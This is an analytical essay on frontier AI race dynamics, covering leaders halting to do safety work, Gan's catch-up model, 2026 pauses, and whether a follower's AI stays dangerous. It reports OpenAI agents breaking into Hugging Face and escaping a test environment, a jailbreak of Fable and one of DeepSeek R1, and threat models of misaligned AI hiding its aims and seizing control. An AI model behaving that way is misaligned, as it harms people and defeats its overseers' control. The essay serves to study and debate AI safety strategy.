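If the follower is another American company, the government can stop it with a letter. It did something close to this on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both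 models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their models for security checks before release and described participation as voluntary.

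The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both sides. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get Fable to help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after a review.

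The government could act so quickly because it used export control law. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, without going through the usual rulemaking process. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible, though the government had never before used export controls on access to an AI model. He is less sure that the controls cover people who only use a model over the internet, since the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that applying the law this way is a stretch.

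According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), government pressure also led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a de facto licensing system, which Congress has never explicitly authorised. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the administration still hadn't published its framework by October, so it wasn't clear which models the framework covered.

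The government can take an American company's best model off the market in an afternoon, but that doesn't necessarily stop the company from building a better one. Anthropic's account mentions no order to stop training, and a company that loses its customers can still use its models for its own research. The June order restricted internal use only by barring foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warns that these employees could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. To be certain of holding a follower back, the government would also have to restrict training and internal use, and check that the company complied.

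A leading company also can't count on the government to target the follower. In June the administration acted against one of the two front-runners, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to do the same to other models with similar cyber abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already cut ties with Anthropic, celebrated the order. If the top two companies are days or weeks apart, an 18-day halt to the leader's research could put the other ahead.

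## How much time for safety does a lead buy?

A leader that can't stop the follower can still use its lead for safety. It slows or halts development of more capable AI, moves chips and researchers to safety work, and returns to full speed before the follower catches up. If the lead is long enough, the leader gets control of its own system without attacking anyone.

The plan makes more sense now than it did a few years ago. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how more capable models behave. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and they can do some of the research themselves.

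### How long can the leader halt?

In Gan's model, the gap G stands at G₀ when the leader halts. It then shrinks each month by the follower's own progress, a, and by the share δ that diffusion closes:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Solving this gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Gan writes u for δG₀/a. Since δG₀ is the monthly progress that diffusion supplies at the halt, u compares diffusion with the follower's own research. The catch-up time is then

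T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

Suppose the follower kept pace with the leader until the halt. Its speed was a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing T* by that lag leaves an expression in u alone:

T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

A follower six months behind takes six months to reach the leader's current level if it copies nothing. It takes longer if it relies on copying, because it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

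| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | u | How long a leader six months ahead can halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 months |
| 20% | 0.25 | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 4 | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 9 | 15.4 months |

Gan used the formula backwards to find how much diffusion would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four- to eight-month lag and a catch-up time of about a year. With a six-month lag, the ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9, so diffusion must supply about 80% of the follower's progress. That share rises to 94% with a four-month lag and falls to 58% with an eight-month lag. The lag and the catch-up time are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, so it isn't clear which row of the table is right.

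The fewer leaks there are, the longer the leader can halt before a given follower catches up. The table can seem to show the opposite because it compares followers with the same lag, and a follower that keeps up mainly by copying must have weak research of its own. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as compute grows, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead extends it to 13.5 months.

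If half of China's progress came from diffusion, an American leader two to eight months ahead could halt for about three to eleven months. If Anthropic and OpenAI were a week apart, the leader could halt for a week or two.

### Slowing down without stopping

The leader can also continue at a reduced speed, v. The gap then moves towards (v − a)/δ. If v is at least a, this level is zero or positive, and the follower never overtakes. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore needs only to match the speed of the follower's own research, however much diffusion adds to the follower's speed.

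In the invented example with scores of 160 and 100, both developers gain 10 points a month, and the follower's own research yields 2 of its 10. The leader's options are then:

| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap moves towards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 points | The leader keeps its lead and could still halt for 12 months |
| 5 | 22.5 points | The leader stays ahead, but could later halt for only about 7 months |
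| 2 | 0 | The leader stays ahead by less and less |
| 1 | Below 0 | The follower overtakes after about 16 months |
| 0 | Below 0 | The follower overtakes after about 12 months |

In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research and can cut this to 0.86% without ever losing first place. The share is so small because his follower does its own research at only 13% of the leader's pace, and because pace rises with the square root of compute:

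50% × 0.131² ≈ 0.86%.

If the leader goes down to 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

Going as slowly as possible isn't the safest choice, though. Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe from either side's AI while the follower races at full speed.

| What the leader does | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety | 29% |
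| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
| Spends 2.5% on capabilities and 5% on safety | 57% |
| Spends 0.85% on capabilities and 5% on safety | 72% |
| Uses only models that are some months old for its research | 87% |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

At 0.85%, the leader takes 47 months to complete a takeoff that would take 18 months at full speed, and most of the danger during that time comes from the follower.

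The twelve-month halt does well because safety research in this model lowers the danger at every later level of capability. A year of this research cuts the danger by almost two thirds at the normal 5% of compute, and by almost 90% if the leader adds the compute it normally spends on capabilities. This rate is another assumption, which Gan derived from an example by Lifland and colleagues. In that example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and strict limits on each company's risk reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. All the figures in the table also assume that the danger from the follower's AI ends when the leader finishes first, and the results depend heavily on that.

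The two worst results count against the risk limits favoured by Lifland and colleagues, who want developers to slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and the AIs are clever enough to help with alignment. For Gan's leader considered alone, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the leader slows down when its AI is most capable, and the follower catches up with an equally capable but less safe one. A leader should probably slow down late in the takeoff if nobody is close behind, but it may have to do so earlier if a follower is racing it. The best time also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the halt works best when it starts after about 15 months, leaving a 49% chance of catastrophe.

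### What is the extra compute worth?

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. He puts the compute ratio at about nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between their leading labs. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) gives a national ratio of about seven to one and puts American labs six to nine months ahead.

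Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. American labs could match China's research speed with a fraction of their compute and use the rest for safety and security. They could also use twice as much compute for research as China does and still have plenty left. Parrack estimates that the American lab's research would be 1.9 times as fast with 3.5 times the compute. This is close to the result of Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Under that rule, the American lab could match its rival with only 29% of the compute it normally uses for research.

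But if the leader only matches its rival's research, its lead shrinks towards nothing, because the rival also copies the leader's work. If the leader did any less research, the rival would overtake it. Parrack's plan therefore depends on using the time to stop theft and distillation, which he also recommends.

Parrack's numbers also fit badly with Gan's. Gan's follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace, while Parrack's research advantage of 1.9 to 1 implies 53%. Chinese labs may get less out of their chips than American labs do, which would explain some of the difference. But if 53% is closer to the truth, a six-month lead allows a halt of about seven months instead of twelve. The leader would also have to keep about 14% of its compute on capability research, instead of less than 1%, to stay ahead.

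Cutting the compute used for capabilities research gains a leader the least time when it needs time most. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a leader could match its rival's spending on capabilities and put everything else into safety. But he points out that once AI does all the AI research, progress may be so fast that cutting compute to a fifth or a tenth gains only a moderate amount of calendar time. In Gan's takeoff, the second half of the capability scale takes about three months. With a tenth of the research compute, it would take about eight, a gain of about five months.

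Parrack considers three ways the argument from compute could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* agrees that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It says China could match the chips used in leading American training runs at the time, about 100,000, but projects that a single frontier model will need millions by 2030 if the trend continues. If America has nine times as much compute as China, any American company with more than a ninth of the American total has more than all of China. Pooling would shrink the leader's advantage, but it wouldn't by itself put China in front.

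Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. An American lab with twice its rival's compute would need half its usual research compute to match the rival, leaving much less for safety. This is a serious objection to slowing down without export controls. But selling the chips would also remove most of the American advantage if the United States raced. Alexander estimates that the safety rules under discussion when he wrote would have added only 1 or 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage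 to about 9.8 times.

The last possibility is that the United States slows down too much and China gets ahead. Lifland and colleagues answer that the United States can speed up again if China comes close. But the government might not notice in time, because public scores leave out private models and a theft of weights could go undetected. An American lab that fell behind could still recover if it kept its advantage in compute, because its research would be faster and China would no longer have a leader to copy.

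Even if American and Chinese AI were equally good, Parrack expects the United States to have at least nine times as many AI workers as China for its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If three labs each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much. This advantage is a good reason to think losing the research lead wouldn't be a military disaster, provided China doesn't reach superintelligence first. But it isn't evidence about whether the time gained would be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

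### How much time would be enough?

Early in 2026, Greenblatt put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone else, he thought it would be perhaps 20%. With a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, it would be substantially lower, but he didn't expect anyone to have such a lead. He doesn't believe that today's safety methods would work on AI far more capable than humans, partly because people couldn't understand much of what it did, even after investigating. Developers might reach that kind of AI quickly once research is automated. The main hope is that earlier AI systems improve the safety methods before then, but three months may not be long enough.

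Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks developers can learn an almost endless amount about what can go wrong from current models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the right choices about how to train, inspect and hold back models can make the risk very small. He still rejects a full stop because he thinks it is infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, and expects the technology to bring great benefits. Anthropic would lose a lot of money in a long pause, so it has an interest in believing that a shorter slowdown is enough.

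Greenblatt objected that an earlier essay by Amodei relied too much on evidence about current models. If automated research compresses years of progress into one, the dangerous systems may work quite differently from current ones. An extra year spent on current models would then help less than Amodei expects.

The AI Futures Project thinks that a year or two is far too short to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that doing so would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't think that researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that slowdown, the group concludes that the extra years would probably have to come from an agreement with China. It still estimates that a year of breathing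 room would substantially reduce the risk, though in its example the remaining risk is 40%.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in his 2025 essay "Control Inversion" that people can't keep meaningful control of a superintelligence, however large the developer's lead. Controlling it would mean opposing something faster and better at strategy than they are. Even if it were perfectly aligned, it would think too fast and too deeply for people to understand its decisions, so their approval would mean little. Competition would also push developers to give it increasing authority. On this view, a leader that spends an extra year on safety and then builds a superintelligence would still lose control.

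Aguirre's argument is strong against having people check each decision as a superintelligence makes it. It is weaker if the AI wants to be correctable and reports problems without being asked, because its owners wouldn't have to outwit it. But no one knows how to build such an AI reliably, and a developer would need good evidence that it had built one before giving up the option of turning back.

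If Greenblatt is right, American companies' lead over China reduces the risk somewhat, but most people would still find the remaining risk unacceptable. Amodei's year or two is longer than the halt most of these numbers allow, and about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes better policies could secure. On the other two views, no lead anyone expects is long enough.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, which gives a first small indication of what a developer loses and gains by pausing. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused frontier training and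 moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to Axios, the pause covered some of its reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Less than three weeks later, another agent got out of its test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It covered training, evaluation and runs in which the newest models used tools, but not ChatGPT or other public products,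 according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one, so it lost more time than the eleven-day pause.

OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, since its newest model was roughly level with Anthropic's in mid-November. But the two pauses came to only about 25 days. At the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is worth

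14 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point,

which is too little for the index to detect. Anthropic wasn't moving at full speed either. 北京商报 reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The tie in November therefore shows that a leading company can survive a pause of a few weeks, and not much about a pause of several months.

Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in total. He argues that a steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks and been just as fast overall. That is plausible for small slowdowns, but it can't be true of a year's halt.

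The safety benefits were modest. Two weeks in August didn't give OpenAI a reliable way to contain the models it already had. Making a superintelligence safe would presumably take much more work.

Anthropic has since announced its own delay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), it is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

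The length of a pause can be very different from the delay it causes, because other research continues. Lifland estimated the effect of each of these measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a similar estimate for a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on capability research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
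| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

These central estimates all come from the AI Futures Project and are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained by the cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. If Parrack's ratio is right, American labs also couldn't go much below the cap without China eventually overtaking them.

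In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's offer is absurdly small. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. If self-improving AI went through six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would add up to twelve weeks. Even the four weeks that Lifland expects would be a small part of the lead over China, though longer than the week that separated Anthropic from OpenAI in November.

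## If the first developer's AI stays under control, is the second's still a danger?

Suppose the leader halts in time, uses its lead to do the safety work and builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. The follower is a few months behind, has done less safety work and keeps going. The leader's success does not make the follower's AI any safer. Whether the follower's AI could still cause a catastrophe depends on what the leader's AI can do to prevent one.

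### When does the danger end?

Gan runs his takeoff model under two rules. Under the first, the danger from both AIs ends as soon as either developer finishes its takeoff, for example because the winner steps in to protect everyone. This rule produces the 29% chance of catastrophe after a twelve-month halt. Under the second, the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes its own takeoff, as if the leader's superintelligence gave no protection.

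| What the developers do | Danger ends when the first finishes | Follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone halts for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both halt for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader spends 0.85% on capabilities and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

The 24-month mutual halt shows the difference best. Both sides do safety research during the halt, and afterwards the leader finishes first. At that point the follower is still well short of halfway up the capability scale, and Gan puts three quarters of the danger of a full-speed takeoff in the second half. The first rule leaves that half out for the follower. The second rule includes all of it, and the follower goes through it with less safety knowledge than the leader, because Gan assumes it learns at half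 the leader's normal rate. Two years at that rate multiply the danger at each later level by

e^(−0.043 × 24) ≈ 0.36,

which is a useful reduction but leaves more than a third of the danger.

The choice of rule also changes what the leader should do. Under the first rule, a twelve-month halt is the best of the leader's solo options in the table. Under the second, the halt achieves very little, and the slowest option does better. With the slowest option, the leader takes so long to finish that the follower has time for more safety research. Both rules give this option the same result because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, so there is no later danger to add.

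These figures come from assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts, but they show how much depends on what happens after the leader has finished.

The truth could lie anywhere between the two rules. If the leader's AI removed a share d of the follower's remaining danger, the chance of catastrophe after the 24-month halt would be

1 − 0.93 × (0.21/0.93)^(1 − d).

This comes to 56% if the leader's AI removes 50% of the danger, 20% if it removes 90%, and 8% if it removes 99%, so a fairly good defence would still leave a large risk.

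### Defence with a head start

The leader has a superintelligence for a while before the follower does. The leader can use that time to find and fix flaws in the software that runs power grids and banks, prepare for engineered diseases, and set up ways to detect an AI that has escaped.

The model of attack and defence by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also covers this case. With L for the lag, and A and D for the times needed to prepare an attack and a defence, an attack by the later AI on a leader that defends itself succeeds only if

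L + A < D.

The lag now helps the defender. If the follower is three months behind and its AI needs two months to prepare an attack, the leader has five months to get ready. It could finish a four-month programme of software repairs, but not vaccine factories that take eighteen months to build. Engineers can also start work before any superintelligence exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers put serious effort into finding and patching flaws in advance, perhaps with automated tools.

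In their model, though, the defender only has to protect itself. An uncontrolled AI could kill a great many people without ever defeating the leader's AI, so D here has to be the time it takes to protect everybody, which could be far longer.

The leader would probably have more resources. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 forum post, points out that a defensive AI may have legal access to money, staff and communication channels, as well as public credibility and help from the authorities. An escaped AI would have to steal or hide much of what it used. But the follower's AI may not need to escape. If it conceals its aims, it can run in the follower's data centres, with the follower's money and approval, until it is ready to act.

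### Copying the other side's strategy

Paul Christiano makes a more general argument for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that whatever strategy an uncontrolled AI could use to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too. If an uncontrolled AI would get ahead by investing, building factories or settling space, people with controlled AIs can do the same. If they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

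If the assumption holds, a leader with a large head start can let the follower's AI have its small share and doesn't have to stop the follower. But the mathematical results behind the assumption cover only particular kinds of game, so it is closer to an intuition than a theorem.

Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. For example, making an AI safe may make it less capable, and people may coordinate badly. People also need food, air and protection from disease, which an AI doesn't, so an uncontrolled AI could harm them in ways they couldn't harm it. They may care less than an AI does about the distant future, and so let the AI take a larger share of it. In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an uncontrolled AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

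People's physical vulnerability seems the most serious of these. Copying an opponent's strategy works when the strategy builds something up, but not when it is an attack. If an uncontrolled AI releases a pathogen, its opponents gain nothing by releasing one too. So an AI with 1% of the world's resources might be able to cause a catastrophe, even if the assumption is right about long-run shares of resources. An AI that hides its existence has a further advantage, because nobody can copy the strategy of an opponent they don't know about.

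Wei Dai, another researcher, objected in the same discussion that an AI that accepts correction has to respect its users' mistakes, which an uncontrolled AI could exploit. For example, users who fail to understand a subtle strategy can't approve copying it. Christiano replied that they wouldn't have to understand it, because they could ask their AI to gain influence that they can use later, and to make sure they stay in control of it. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier descriptions of correctable AI involved much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano seemed to assume narrow requests when he argued that the AI would be safe, but broad ones when he argued that it could compete.

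Christiano said the narrow systems were only a step in training. The AI that people used would learn what resources are worth from an even smarter AI, and it would follow what users would want on reflection. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the leader would still have to trust its AI's view of what people would want on reflection in the very cases where people can't follow its reasoning. A leader unwilling to do that will be slower than an AI that acts without human oversight.

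### Why the later AI might still win

Attack may be easier than defence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will make possible some technologies that are cheap to attack with and infeasibly hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period first. For example, AI may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but AI that can attack them will probably arrive before that work is finished.

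Defense looks harder in biology than in software, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up offensive AI, since both may need the same abilities.

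The defender also has to hold out in every area where a loss would be enough for a takeover, however good its defences are elsewhere. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "single domain theorem". A defender with a 95% chance of holding out in each of five such areas has only a 77% chance of holding out in all five, if the areas are independent.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a formal model in which defensive AI that detects and responds to trouble reduces ordinary, reversible losses but does little about rare, irreversible ones that hit the whole financial system. To prevent those, the AI has to remove vulnerabilities beforehand. Copies of the same monitor also share blind spots. Both points seem to apply to an AI takeover, though it differs from a financial crisis. If the first developer guards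 everything with copies of one superintelligence, they all have the same weaknesses, and a later AI only has to find one of them.

#### A defender that has to obey the law

The leader's AI also has to follow rules that an uncontrolled AI can ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a defensive AI are legally responsible for it. Their AI can't break into servers, spend stolen money or manipulate people, and the AI it is trying to stop can do all three.

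What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. A private company can protect its customers' systems but has few rights outside them. A police force can act only after somebody has broken the law, and only in its own territory. An army or secret service can act abroad, but that may start a war. So if the follower is a company in the same country, the police may be able to step in once its AI commits a crime. If the follower is a foreign programme whose government thinks its AI is safe, the leader is left with persuasion or force. If an AI could gain power without breaking any law, such as by influencing people, a defender would have no legal grounds to stop it.

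In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attack is easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good AIs enough, and the good AIs would lack resources. He thinks only extreme measures would work, such as using force to stop anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or defending the world with a friendly AI that no longer accepts correction. If the first developer chose the last option, it would give up the control over its own AI that it had used its lead to gain.

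The first developer might still lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that starts out aligned with its developers' aims may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

How well the first developer could defend everyone depends on the type of attack and the length of its lead. A few months might be enough to fix most of the important software, though someone would still have to install the fixes in every old hospital and power station. Protecting the world against new diseases would probably take longer than that.

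### Giving the follower the safety methods

The leader could instead try to make the follower's AI safe. Gan estimates what this would achieve if the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes.

| What the leader does | Follower learns at half the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's progress |
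|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Spends 7.7% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In a full-speed race, sharing barely helps, because the leader hasn't learned much that it could share. After a twelve-month halt, sharing halves the chance of catastrophe. A leader that can't rely on its defences therefore benefits far more from a halt if it shares what it learns.

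The model makes sharing safety knowledge look easier than it would be. In Gan's equations, safety knowledge has no effect on the speed of capability research, so the follower gets the benefit without slowing down. Real safety methods may need compute, delay a release or make the AI less useful. They may also not work on the follower's AI, since part of what keeps a system under control could depend on how that system works. A follower that has copied the leader's design would have less trouble using the leader's methods.

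#### What can the leader share?

Some safety work reveals little about how to build a more capable AI. This probably includes tests for hidden aims and records of what went wrong and which precautions failed. Training methods can reveal more. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, came partly out of safety research but also made chatbots much more useful. The most valuable safety tool might be the leader's own superintelligence, which could do the follower's alignment research, but the leader can't share it without giving up its lead.

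If the leader wants only to prevent a catastrophe, it can accept some leakage of this kind, especially after it has finished its own safety work. But if it wants exclusive control, it has a reason to withhold anything that brings a second superintelligence closer, even if sharing it would make that superintelligence safer.

#### Would the follower use it?

The follower has a good reason to accept the first developer's safety methods, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger the follower's own staff and country first. Applying an existing method is also faster than developing a new one. If a method takes nine months to develop and two months to apply, a follower that would never spend nine months on safety might spend two.

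But a follower in a hurry may not want to spend even two. If its rival already has a superintelligence, the rival could use every extra week to act against it. Running complicated software from that rival without understanding it would also be foolish, so the follower would probably prefer published methods and tests that its own engineers can check. The followers that most need the help are the ones that don't believe their AI is dangerous, and they are the least likely to accept any delay.

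An agreement could require both sides to do the same safety research and let each check the other. Gan's results suggest this would matter most if the takeoff is slow. With a 36-month takeoff, a 36-month mutual halt leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, even if the danger ends when the leader finishes. The follower accounts for 8.9 percentage points of that. Equal safety research reduces the total to 1.5%.

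### If both stay under control

If the second developer is as careful as the first, both superintelligences are under control. Some people would prefer this to a single superintelligence, because they worry about the owners as well as the AI.

Tom Davidson, who studies sudden seizures of power at the research group Forethought, explained that worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and democracy has been the exception. Countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to compete with each other, but with advanced AI they may not. A very small group that controlled the AI might then be able to take over. A second superintelligence controlled by someone else could expose such a plan or help people resist it.

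Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, even if most of them are not aligned with human values. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single superintelligence gives humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many, about a tenth would be aligned, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Wu adds that an AI might protect people to stop a rival from benefiting from human extinction. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders.

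The danger from the second AI depends on whether one controlled superintelligence is enough to protect people from an uncontrolled one. Suppose there are two, and each has an independent chance p of being under control. If one controlled AI is enough to protect people, they are safe with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If one uncontrolled AI is enough to destroy everything, the probability is only p². When p is 50%, adding a second superintelligence raises the chance of safety from 50% to 75% in the first case and lowers it to 25% in the second. The chances probably aren't independent, though. If the second developer copied the first's methods, both AIs probably have the same faults, so adding the second changes the chance of safety less in either case.

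Even if both AIs are certain to obey their owners, the owners may fight. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), imagines a growing number of people with obedient AIs that can improve themselves. Whoever first orders an AI to hide, build automated factories and prepare an attack probably wins. Herd expects the most ruthless owner to do this first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. He thinks the world could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided nuclear war with each other, but there are only nine of them.

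One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument, because if the first attack wins so reliably, the first developer could use it to stop everyone else, which Herd had said would be difficult. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be bloody, so a decent leader might delay it until somebody worse acts. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that attackers keep their advantage even against superintelligences that expect an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a failed attack could end the attacker's trade with the other side and bring sanctions from several rivals at once.

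*Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* raises the possibility that a hundred governments, companies and rich individuals could each have an obedient AGI, which ordinary people could rent with some limits on its values. That would spread power more widely than two superintelligences would, but if Herd is right, it would also create a hundred owners who might attack first.

The second superintelligence's location also matters. A superintelligence in a rival state could stop the first developer's government from dominating the world, but it would do little to protect that government's own citizens. For decades, American power limited what the Soviet Union could do abroad but gave Soviet citizens little protection at home. A second company in the same country is better placed to expose or resist the first, unless the government takes control of both.

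## Should a careful developer race to be first?

Safety-motivated racing means a developer tries to be first because it expects to be more careful than its rivals. This lowers the risk of a catastrophe if the careful developer usually wins, stays careful while hurrying, and can then protect everyone from the AIs that come later. If its rival still builds an equally dangerous AI, the careful developer has only added a second dangerous AI.

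### The case for racing

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its AI to have, calls Anthropic's position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI would be built even if every company in the democratic countries stopped working on it. He wrote that the formula for building it is very simple, and that authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could make them stop.

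The bet also requires rivals to be less careful, and there is some evidence that they are. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests by 2025. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are about misuse and don't show who would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

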